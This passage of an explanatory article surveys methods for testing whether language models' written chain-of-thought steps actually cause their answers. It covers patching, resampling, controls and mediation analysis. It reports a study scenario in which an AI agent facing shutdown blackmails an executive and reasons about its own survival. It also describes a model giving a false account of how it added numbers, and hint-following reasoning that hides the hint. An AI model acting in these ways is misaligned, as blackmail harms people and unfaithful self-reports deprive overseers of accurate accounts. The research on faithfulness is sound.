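Patching can somewhat understate a step's role for two technical reasons. First, a text edit changes a token at every layer, but a patch after layer 8, the main setting for Qwen3-4B, changes it only in later layers. The earlier layers still process "Sorn", and later tokens can pick up the old name from them. Second, the invented names differ in length, so a patch sometimes carries over only part of a name. However, activations in early layers still closely reflect which token the model has just read, so replacing them is partly equivalent to replacing the token.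 Patching therefore partly shares editing's weakness, because the model may read the new name from the patched position and continue from it, whatever it did in the original run.

Patching can also put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose all the model's natural states lie within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Replacing the first coordinate of the second state with that of the first gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

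$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

Grant and colleagues found that three widely used intervention methods shift a model's activations outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers don't respond to them. Others activate pathways that are inactive in normal runs, and can produce the expected answer through those pathways instead of the usual ones.

In the lookup experiment, the tester swaps all the activations at a token, not single coordinates, so each swapped state is one the model did produce in some run. But that state now sits among tokens from a different run, which makes the combination unnatural.

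Different ways of patching can also lead to opposite conclusions. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replaced the activations at the written reasoning with activations from runs without a chain of thought. They measured how much this reduced the probability of a reference answer, compared with patching random tokens elsewhere. On StrategyQA, their 0-to-1 index averaged 0.0000 across the layers of Qwen3-4B and 0.0555 across those of Qwen3-1.7B. Here the smaller model depended more on its written reasoning, the reverse of the result on lookup chains.

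Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks, because a model can answer many StrategyQA questions from memory. Part may come from averaging over all layers. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model can read its written steps in early layers and move the information to other tokens, after which patching the steps has no effect. The effect had also disappeared by layer 20 of 36 in the lookup experiment. The numbers from Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also need some caution, because their table gives identical figures for two unrelated models, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B.

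The choice of corrupted prompt can also affect how important a step appears. In the older model GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the layers that seemed to store facts stood out two to five times more strongly when they corrupted the prompt with random noise than when they swapped in a similar name. They recommend the swap because noise may break the model's normal mechanisms, and the lookup experiment follows this advice.

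Patching is therefore a different intervention with its own errors. A step that passes both tests is better supported than one that passes only the text edit, because an inconsistency in the visible text cannot explain the patching result.

### Letting the model write the alternative

Another way to avoid unnatural text is to have the model write the replacement. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. They compared the two in a scenario in which an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs, the model decides to blackmail the executive.

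The researchers inserted sentences that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the model's reasoning. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model continue from the chosen point many times and picked a continuation with the desired meaning. Most off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail rate, while some on-policy sentences reduced it by up to 100%. In one case, after the handwritten line "Actually, I'm not sure about this", the model went on analysing the executive's keycard.

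So an unnatural edit can understate the text's importance as well as overstate it. Which error is more likely seems to depend on the task. A false name in a lookup chain gives the model a specific thing to look up next, but the model can easily ignore a stray expression of doubt. On mathematics problems, the model ignored handwritten insertions 9.2% of the time and its own resampled ones 32.3% of the time, the opposite of the pattern in the blackmail scenario.

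Resampling can also measure the role of a step that is already there. The tester deletes sentence $S_i$ and everything after it, lets the model continue many times, and keeps the continuations in which the replacement sentence $T_i$ means something different. The score compares the resulting outcomes $A'$ with the outcomes $A$ when the original sentence stays:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

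$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. Using only continuations the model might have written anyway brings the test closer to premise 3.

A deleted idea may come back a few sentences later, in which case the score understates its importance. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stopped coming back, and counted the rounds this took. After one deletion, all types of sentence had looked about equally important. With repeated resampling, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them completely had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

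Besides requiring extra computation, resampling can only test alternatives that the model actually writes. A model that reliably looks up Blick's mentor will almost never write "Grem", so a tester who wants to know what would follow from "Grem" has to insert it.

### Controls for the disturbance

Testers can strengthen premise 2 by adding interventions that cause a similar disturbance without supplying the relevant content. In the lookup experiment, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane included several:

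| Control | What the tester does | How often the answer changed to the new name or its implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | Puts the same activations at tokens outside the step | 8.9–12.5% in Qwen3-4B |
| Shuffled target | Uses activations for a name from another question | 1–15% |
| After the answer | Patches once the model has already answered | 0% |

The location matters, since the same activations are far less effective at random positions. The shuffled target checks that the model does not simply repeat whatever name the tester injects. These controls, and the requirement that the model give a predicted answer, make general disruption a poor explanation for most of the patching results.

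Comparing selected tokens with random ones is useful even when the selected tokens account for little of an effect. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports an experiment that changed a prompt and patched selected tokens in the response to measure how much of the resulting change they accounted for. The selected tokens accounted for at most 16.2% of the effect in a Gemma 4 model and 19.3% in a DeepSeek model. This was still about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as the same number of random tokens, which suggests that the method selected tokens that mattered, although most of the effect remained unexplained.

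The source of the activations needs a control too. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (Tai, 2026) considers patches that restore a correct answer after a misleading prompt has changed it. Such a patch may work only because it interrupts the faulty computation. To show that the patch's content matters, the tester must also try random values, zeros and activations from another layer.

Text edits need their own controls. The lookup experiment's controls are all patches, so there is no baseline for the 88.2%. The obvious control is a paraphrase that preserves the meaning, such as "Blick's mentor is Sorn" in place of "Step 1: Sorn". If paraphrases changed 5% of answers and false names changed 88%, rewording alone would explain little of the effect. Lanham and colleagues compared accuracy for their paraphrases, but the tester should also count changed answers, because changes from right to wrong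 and from wrong to right can cancel out.

Unlike a paraphrase, a false name introduces a contradiction. The tester could control for this too by inserting a false statement about someone unrelated to the question. If the model still answers Tavo after that edit, but answers Plun after "Step 1: Grem", the mere presence of a falsehood did not cause the change.

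## Computation the written steps leave out

Even if a tester has ruled out every kind of disturbance and shown that the answer depends on a written step, the tester still hasn't established premise 4, that nothing left out of the written steps mattered materially to the answer. A language model can do a lot of computation that it doesn't write down.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new activations for the token and can bring in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 36 layers that each output 4,096 numbers per token, or about 147,000 in all. The model then uses the final layer's output to choose a single token to write.

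When a model answers "What is 36 + 59?" after writing three lines of working, it can attend to "36" and "59" in the question as well as to those lines. It can also attend to activations at the tokens of the working, which can hold information that the words don't express. For instance, the model might already have computed 95 by the time it writes "First". This is presumably why meaningless filler tokens can raise accuracy, as Redwood Research found with Claude Opus 4.5. Each one gives the model another pass through its layers.

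A model can do only a limited number of consecutive calculation steps without writing anything down, because a result that appears only in the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a written token. The model may therefore need its written steps on long problems, but it doesn't necessarily write down everything it uses.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what happens inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku during simple tasks. The researchers drew attribution graphs, diagrams of how internal features contribute to one another and to the output. One task was adding 36 and 59.

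Haiku used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and something like a memorized addition table to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results lead to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

To check that the last-digit feature had this role, the researchers intervened on it in a different context, where Haiku was completing an academic citation. The same feature for 6 plus 9 helped Haiku predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

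Haiku can also use an intermediate result without writing it. Given a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3, it wrote only 27. Its features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards writing 9, but the multiplication caused those features to also activate others that used 9 to compute the product.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The attribution graph showed nothing like this school method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The two methods can produce the same wrong answer. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, and so would a size estimate that was ten too low. An estimate that was ten too high would give 105, which can't result from forgetting to carry.

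The prompt asked for a one-word answer, so Haiku had already written 95 when it was asked to explain itself, and the explanation could not have influenced the answer. The case therefore did not test a chain of thought. It shows that a model can add using methods it does not describe, and that its account of its own method can be wrong. It doesn't show what Haiku would do if it wrote "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before giving the total. Haiku might then take the carried 1 from the text, and editing that 1 might change the answer.

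The same study did trace some chains of thought. In one, Haiku used the square root of 64 to work out the square root of 0.64, as it had written. In another, it worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested, which is a problem for premise 5.

### When either route is enough, and when both are needed

Unwritten computation can make a test fail or make it pass, depending on how it combines with the text.

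Suppose a model writes "30 + 50 = 80, 6 + 9 = 15, 80 + 15 = 95" and has also computed 95 internally. Either the written steps or the internal computation is enough to produce the answer. If the tester deletes the written steps, the model still answers 95, so it fails the test even if it had been using them. The result of editing the steps is harder to predict, because the text and the internal computation then give different answers. If the tester changes the last step to "80 + 14 = 94" and the model answers 94, it passes, but the tester learns nothing about the internal computation.

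Now suppose the model needs both the last digit and its size estimate of 92 to find the answer, but writes only "The sum ends in 5". If the tester changes this line to "The sum ends in 4", the model answers 94, the closest number to 92 that ends in 4. It passes, even if the tester requires an answer that agrees with the edited step. But a reader couldn't tell from the written step why the original answer was 95 and not 45.

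| What the answer needs | Tester disrupts the text | Tester disrupts the unwritten route | Tester disrupts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |
| Only the unwritten route | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
| Either one | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |
| Both | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Someone who edits only the text gets only the first column of results. These results can't distinguish a model that needs only the text from one that needs both the text and the unwritten route, or a model that ignores the text from one that could use either route. The second column would distinguish the models in each pair, but the tester has to find the unwritten route before filling it in. The table also simplifies by treating each route as needed or not needed, whereas real routes may contribute to different degrees.

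### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose two people throw stones at a bottle, and both hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one stone had hit it. So if a cause is something the effect would not have happened without, neither stone counts as a cause of the bottle breaking.

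Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on the internals of neural networks takes a counterfactual view of causation for granted. In the modern form that the philosopher David Lewis gave this view in 1973, an event E depends on C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. Activation patching and edits to the written steps both check the second half of this definition. Mueller objects that such methods will systematically miss causes that are each sufficient for the same effect. If a model writes an intermediate result in two places in its chain of thought, changing either one alone may have no effect, and both steps will seem unnecessary. The tester could change several steps at once, but a chain of ten steps has 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all.

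Preemption is a related problem. This time the first stone breaks the bottle, and the second flies through the space where the bottle was. The second would have broken it if the first hadn't. System B, the imaginary calculator with the unwritten estimate, has a backup like the second stone. Changing 42 to 420 triggers this backup, so B fails the test even though it took its original answer from the written sum.

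Overdetermination and preemption can give the same test result, but they have different implications for premise 4. In overdetermination, the unwritten route also contributed to the answer in the original run, so the written steps left out a cause. In preemption, the unwritten route was a backup that wasn't used, so the written steps may have left out nothing that contributed to the answer.

Lewis's own solution was to count C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences connects them, even if E does not depend directly on C. A tester could do this by tracing a written step's influence from one activation to the next. But as Mueller points out, dependence does not always carry through a chain. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life.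 Similarly, if a model writes "6 + 9 = 14", corrects this to 15 and answers 95, the correction depended on the mistake and the answer depended on the correction, but the model would also have answered 95 without the mistake.

Mueller cites conditions from Joseph Halpern's work that guarantee that if a middle event depends on a first event, and a last event depends on the middle one, then the last depends on the first. In one version, the first event must be able to produce every possible state of the middle one, and every path from the first event to the last must go through the middle one. Written steps do not meet the second condition, because the model can attend directly to the question when it answers. So showing that a hint changed the written steps, and separately that changing the steps changes the answer, does not show that the hint changed the answer.

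### An index of how much depends on the written steps

The 0-to-1 index that Sathyanarayanan and colleagues published in February 2026, the CoT Mediation Index, compares patching the written reasoning with patching random tokens. For a layer $\ell$, $D_{\text{text}}$ is the fall in the log-probability of the reference answer when they patch the reasoning, or zero if it does not fall. $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average fall when they patch the same number of tokens elsewhere. The index is

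$$\text{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\; D_{\text{text}} - D_{\text{random}})}{D_{\text{text}} + D_{\text{random}}}$$

They set it to zero when both falls are tiny, put a lower limit on the denominator, and define bypass as $1 - \text{CMI}_\ell$.

If patching the reasoning lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.6 and patching random tokens lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. If both lower it by 0.6, the index is 0 and bypass is 1, even though patching the reasoning nearly halved the answer's probability. A bypass of 1 therefore means that the reasoning affected the answer no more than the random tokens did, not that it had no effect.

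The study covered 11 models from the Phi, Qwen and DialoGPT families, with 20 StrategyQA questions. These are some of the results, averaged over all layers:

| Model | Mean index | Mean bypass | Layers with an index above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 0.8770 | 32 of 32 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 0.9180 | 20 of 32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 0.9445 | 11 of 28 |
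| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.9935 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.9986 | 1 of 36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0 of 36 |

Larger models did not score higher. Phi-4 is nearly four times the size of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, but its index is less than a tenth of the smaller model's. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues think this is because Microsoft trained the smaller model specifically for reasoning, which is plausible but hard to establish from one pair of models.

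The experiment cannot establish that these models do most of their reasoning outside the written steps, even though bypass was high. The reasoning in the prompts consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence from the data set, not text the models wrote, and a model might use the two differently. The patching could also have lowered the index artificially. According to the method description, the patch copies activations from the same token positions in a shorter prompt without the reasoning. In that prompt, "Final answer: Yes" comes directly after the question, where the longer prompt has the beginning of the reasoning. Some of the copied activations could therefore contain the answer, which would keep its probability from falling.

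The results on two other data sets are even less informative. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the index was zero for 17 of 20 answers, but the "reasoning" in these prompts was only the phrase "Let's think step by step", so there were no written steps to bypass.

The researchers also tested DialoGPT-large, an older model built for conversation, on 20 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, this time with full written solutions. The index ranged from 0 on five problems to 0.868 on one, averaging about 0.37. The researchers suggest that the model relies more on the text when it is less confident of the answer, but the problem with the second-lowest confidence had an index of 0. They also describe the high-bypass cases as right for the wrong reasons, but the model would hardly ever have been right without the solutions, since it then gave 19 of the 20 correct answers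 a probability below 1 in 1,000.

### Concepts shared by the direct answer and the reasoning

The test in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), which switches off the internal features that a direct answer shares with the written reasoning, also puts a number on their effect. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the model's activations at the answer position in the direct run. A sparse autoencoder expresses $\mathbf{r}$ approximately as a sum of features with strengths $\mathbf{a}$, and the matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ turns feature strengths back into activations. The mask $\mathbf{m}$ is 1 for each feature that is also active when the model answers after a chain of thought, and 0 for the rest. To remove the shared features, the researchers subtract their contribution:

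$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}[\mathbf{a} \odot \mathbf{m}]$$

They then measure how much less probable the original answer $\hat{y}$ has become:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}')$$

They did this for five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on four data sets. Averaged across layers, $\Delta p$ ranged from 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K to 0.924 for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In the latter case, removing the same number of randomly chosen features active only in the direct run reduced the probability by just 0.178, so the shared features did matter to the direct answer.

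One might expect them to matter most when the two runs have most in common. To check this, the researchers divided the questions at the median, both by how similar the features of the two runs were and by how large $\Delta p$ was. Among questions with high similarity, 54% had a large effect, compared with about 50% of all questions:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{large effect} \mid \text{high similarity})}{P(\text{large effect})} \approx \frac{0.54}{0.50} = 1.08$$

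A lift of 1 would mean no association, so a high similarity score is very little evidence that the shared concepts produced the answer. The researchers suggest two reasons for the mismatch between similarity and causal effect. Removing a feature may have little effect if another pathway does the same job (overdetermination), and the autoencoder may fail to represent some features that matter.

Even a high $\Delta p$ is weak evidence that the model used its written steps. The direct run has no written steps, so removing features from it cannot show what the steps did. The researchers also removed the shared features from the run with the chain of thought and found similarly large effects, but they did so at the answer position, where a feature could have come from the written steps or directly from the question. A model that worked out the answer from the question alone, then wrote reasoning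 on the same subject, could score well in both runs. The study also includes only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought, which are the ones it is most likely to be able to answer without relying on written steps.

The study gives some examples of relevant concepts that seem to be missing from the written steps. When asked what a student should do last before leaving a laboratory, Gemma 2 9B correctly chose "wash hands". In its chain of thought, it just listed the four options in order, called washing hands the first thing to do, and selected it. Some of the shared features were related to safety protocols and laboratory procedures and could well have supported the choice, but the written steps do not mention safety.

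In another example, the same model answered a question about Chinese folk art. One shared feature responds to exam questions translated from Chinese into English, but the chain of thought does not mention translation. It is less obvious that a reader would need to know about this feature. It might have provided a clue to the answer, or it might only have represented the kind of text the model was reading.

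The researchers conclude from such cases that causally important concepts do not always appear in the chain of thought. This seems likely, but the examples don't quite prove it. In each layer, they removed all the shared features together, so $\Delta p$ measures the effect of the whole group and not of the safety feature or the translation feature alone. They also selected the features by hand for their relevance to the question, and another language model wrote the descriptions by summarizing the passages that activated each feature most strongly.

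### What the internal methods can miss

Internal methods can find causes that no edit to the text would reveal, such as Haiku's last-digit route, but they can also miss causes. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a model's activations. For Qwen3-1.7B on LogiQA, it left 1% to 18% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. A concept that exists only in the unexplained part cannot appear among the shared features, however much the model uses it.

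Anthropic likewise says that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. Its attribution graphs do not explain why a token attends to some earlier tokens and not others. When the researchers studied how Haiku begins to answer a harmful request and then refuses in its next sentence, the graphs did not show the main mechanism, which seemed to work through attention.

Researchers also miss some causes because of how they decide what to include. Mueller discusses an earlier analysis of how Pythia 70M, a very small open model, continues a list numbered 1, 2, 3 with 4. The analysis found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but not what activates that feature, because it included only features that measurably changed the final output. Mueller then looked for what activates it and found detectors for particular numbers, which fed into detectors for sequences of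 numbers, which fed into detectors for increasing sequences.

Including every influence of this kind would soon make the graph too large to interpret. Mueller's search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the sampled texts more than how the model continues lists. Mueller recommends searching with more varied texts and checking the results on separate data that differ in controlled ways. This should help distinguish general causes from accidents of the sample, but a tester still could not know when the list of causes was complete.

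## Partial reliance on the written steps

Partial reliance means the answer depends both on the written steps and on something they do not state, such as an unwritten computation or a hint in the prompt. A model that partly relies on its steps can pass a test even when premise 4 is false.

### What a flip rate can hide

Suppose a tester edits one written step in each of 100 questions, and the final answer changes in 60 of them, a 60% flip rate. The answer may depend entirely on the text in those 60 questions and not at all in the other 40. Or every answer may depend partly on the text, with each edit having a 60% chance of changing it. The second case is possible because a language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs.

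The tester needs to run each question several times to distinguish these cases. If the tester runs each edited question 20 times, the first case gives 20 changed answers for 60 of the questions and none for the other 40. In the second case, nearly every question gives between 8 and 16 changed answers, averaging 12. The tester also has to rerun the unedited questions, because some answers will change by chance even without an edit.

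Even then, if the answer changed in 12 of 20 runs, the model could have weighed the text against something else every time, or it could have followed the text completely in 12 runs and ignored it in 8. To distinguish these cases, the tester has to look at the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers within a single run.

Many studies avoid the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable token, but the test then detects an edit's effect only if the answer changes. On a yes-or-no question, an edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the answer unchanged, so the model fails the test. An edit that lowers it from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the answer, so the model passes, although the probability changed only a tenth as much.

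Averages of graded scores can hide the same differences. The index of Sathyanarayanan and colleagues varied widely from one mathematics problem to the next. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) uses an index of the same name and reports values near 0 for many factual questions and up to 0.56 for some logic problems.

### Direct and indirect effects

A hint can influence a model's answer in two ways. The indirect effect occurs when the hint changes the written steps that the model then uses to reach its answer. The direct effect occurs when the model attends to the hint as it answers, regardless of what it wrote. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same two paths and requires a faithful chain of thought to leave no direct one. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the two effects, instead measures how large each one is.

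Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees the prompt $x$ followed by the written steps $c$. The tester first collects the steps $c$ that the model writes without the hint, and the steps $c_h$ that it writes when the prompt includes the hint, $x_h$. The tester then tries all four combinations of prompt and steps. Suppose the probabilities of the hinted answer are:

| | Steps written without the hint ($c$) | Steps written with the hint ($c_h$) |
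|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint ($x$) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the hint ($x_h$) | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The three effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) = 0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$$

$$\text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c) = 0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30$$

$$\text{total} = p(x_h, c_h) - p(x, c) = 0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.50, which is 0.20 less than the total. The difference is the interaction, the extra effect of having the hint and the hint-induced steps together. For example, a strained argument might have little effect on the model's answer by itself, but a larger one when the prompt also includes a professor's agreement with the conclusion.

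No single percentage measures how faithful the written steps are, because the tester can legitimately assign the interaction in more than one way. If the tester credits the text with the indirect effect alone, its share of the total effect is 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%. This measures how much the hint-induced steps add when there is no hint. If the tester also credits the text with the interaction, its share is 0.50 / 0.70, or 71%. This measures how much of the effect would disappear if the tester replaced those steps and left the hint in place, since 0.80 − 0.30 is 0.50. The tester could also split the interaction equally and get 57%, but nothing about the model justifies an equal split.

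The gap between the two shares can be much larger when the routes are redundant, so that either is enough, or joint, so that the model needs both:

| | Neither | Hint alone | Steps alone | Both | Share credited to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 43% or 71% |
| Redundant routes | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 93% or 7% |
| Joint routes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0% or 100% |

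With redundant routes, the direct and indirect effects are 0.65 each and add up to far more than the total effect, so the interaction is negative. With joint routes, both effects are zero, so someone who looked only at them would conclude the hint did nothing.

The text's share also depends on the scale used to measure it. Researchers often use log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because probabilities have little room to move near 0 and 1. On that scale, the text's share in the original example is 50% or 62%, although the four probabilities have not changed.

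*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied mediation analysis to chains of thought in 12 models that are now old. In models trained on human feedback, such as ChatGPT, the question's direct effect on the answer was larger than its indirect effect through the written steps. Models trained on chains of thought had larger indirect effects than the other models. *KisMATH* (2025) found that the mathematical expressions in written reasoning were effective mediators between question and answer in 15 open models. That establishes an indirect effect but doesn't rule out a direct one.

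### A mediation experiment with hints

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used these formulas in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* to study written steps that never mention the hint. The experiment is part of their argument that omitting a hint does not make a chain of thought unfaithful. They released the paper in December 2025, and the results below are from the revised version they prepared for a conference in July 2026.

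The main experiment tested three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 3 4B) on questions from StrategyQA, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. As usual in hint tests, the researchers kept only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. For the mediation analysis, they seem to have used only chains of thought with no hint-related words such as "professor", since they dropped one larger model from OpenbookQA for having written none.

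They used three types of hint, and the balance between the two effects depended on the type:

| Hint | What the prompt contains | Larger effect on the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | A statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, say, (A) | Varied by model and question set |
| Metadata | The suggested answer in a machine-readable XML tag | Usually the direct effect |
| Black squares | Black squares that mark the right answer in worked examples and the suggested answer in the question | Usually the indirect effect |

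Under the professor hint, the direct effect was clearly larger for Gemma 3 4B on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three question sets, so steps that never mentioned the professor still transmitted part of the hint's effect. The omission of a hint from the written steps therefore does not show that those steps played no part in the answer.

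Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata hint gives the answer away and so encourages the model to write a justification afterwards. The black squares are subtler, and the model may reach the marked answer gradually as it writes. This explanation is reasonable, but the two hints also produced samples of very different sizes. On ARC-Easy, Gemma switched to the suggested answer in 2,282 of 2,376 questions with metadata, but in only 69 with black squares. Any addition to a prompt can change what a model writes and sometimes its answer. Some of those 69 switches may therefore have landed on the suggested option by chance, because the text changed, with little direct effect from the hint. A control with an irrelevant addition to the prompt would show how often this happens.

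The researchers do not report the interaction. In the worked example, they would have reported effects of 0.20 and 0.30 and left out the remaining 0.20. Their results therefore show that both routes can matter and which has the larger effect by itself, but not what share of the hint's influence went through the text.

The experiments also included two larger models, Qwen3-32B and a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. Llama again had nonzero indirect effects under the professor hint, as did Qwen on StrategyQA. But under the metadata hint, Qwen's indirect effects were negative. When the prompt had no hint, the steps Qwen had written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than the steps it had written without it. Yet Qwen chose the hinted answer when it had both the hint and the steps written with it, so the switch must have come from the hint's direct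 effect, its interaction with the steps, or both.

### Whether the model copied a stated answer

The indirect effect might come from the chain stating the hinted answer rather than from its reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava print four examples of hint-induced chains, all of which state the hinted answer. One question asks whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without the hint, the model wrote that the mercury's high viscosity would resist the coin, and it answered no. With a professor's hint that the answer was yes, it wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity and would carry the coin along, and ended with "So, the answer is: A) Yes."

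If a tester puts this text after the prompt without the hint, the model can answer yes by repeating the last line. Zaman and Srivastava do not describe removing such lines before measuring the effects. The indirect effect therefore shows that the hint changed the text and that the changed text can change the answer, but it can't show that the claims about mercury had any influence.

The problem also affects the direct effect, which the tester measures by combining the hint with the original steps. In this example those steps end in "No", so the model has to contradict a written answer to follow the hint. This probably reduces the direct effect, which makes it more notable that the direct effect usually dominated under the metadata hint.

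The simplest remedy would be to cut each chain just before it first states an answer. Macar and colleagues did something similar in another part of their resampling study. They asked each question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without it, and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For different values of $i$, they then copied its first $i$ sentences into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and recorded the answers.

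The post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports an experiment of this type with DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-14B. The model generally gave the hinted answer more often as the researchers copied more sentences. The post illustrates this with a model that gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with no copied sentences and 30% of the time with the first 8 of 30. If the model were only repeating a final statement, the rate should stay flat until the end of the chain. The gradual rise suggests that earlier sentences also influence the answer, although a model may state a tentative answer early and then repeat it.

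The way the researchers chose the chains complicates this result. Copying more of a chain will tend to lead towards the answer it ends in, even if no hint influenced the chain. A useful comparison would be with chains that reached the same wrong answer without the hint. As further evidence, though, the post reports that the sentences that most increased the rate of hinted answers tended to be the ones the hint had made more likely.

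Its explanation is that a hint nudges many small choices. A sentence favouring the suggested answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it, and the model drifts towards that answer over dozens of such choices. The researchers call this a hunch that they have not tested systematically. If they are right, a test that edits one sentence at a time could miss most of the text's influence, because each sentence has only a small effect.

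### Scoring each step by degree

A test can register small effects if it measures how far an edit moves the model towards another answer, without waiting for the answer to change. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published such a measure in February 2026. They put an error into one written step, delete every step after it, and look at the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to all possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The margin is the highest logit of any token for the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token. Dividing it by a constant $S$, the typical spread of the model's logits, gives a standardized margin, $\text{LD}$. The score for the step is

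$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

Suppose the margin is 4 with the original steps. An error that reduces it to 2 gives a score of 50, and one that reduces it to −2 gives a score of 150. If the margin rises to 5, the score is −25. The model prefers a wrong token once the margin falls below zero, so a pass-or-fail test would register only scores above 100.

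Ye and colleagues say that dividing by $S$ makes scores comparable between models. But $S$ is the same in all three places in the formula, so it cancels out. Any comparability comes from dividing by the clean margin, but this can produce enormous scores on questions where the model was barely confident.

They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks, with 100 examples of each. In Dyck-n, the model tracks nested brackets to find which closing bracket comes next. In PrOntoQA, it draws conclusions about invented categories from rules such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus". The third task was GSM8K. Besides the average score, they report a "reasoning horizon" for each model and task, which is the step, excluding the first, where an error has the largest average effect.

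| Task | Model | Average score | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-n | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | Step 11 of 12 |
| Dyck-n | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.0 | Step 11 of 12 |
| Dyck-n | Gemma 2 9B | 12.4 | Step 9 of 12 |
| PrOntoQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | Step 16 of 16 |
| PrOntoQA | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84.3 | Step 16 of 16 |
| PrOntoQA | Gemma 2 9B | −52.5 | Step 11 of 16 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | Step 6 of 8 |
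| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.1 | Step 5 of 8 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B | 61.5 | Step 6 of 8 |

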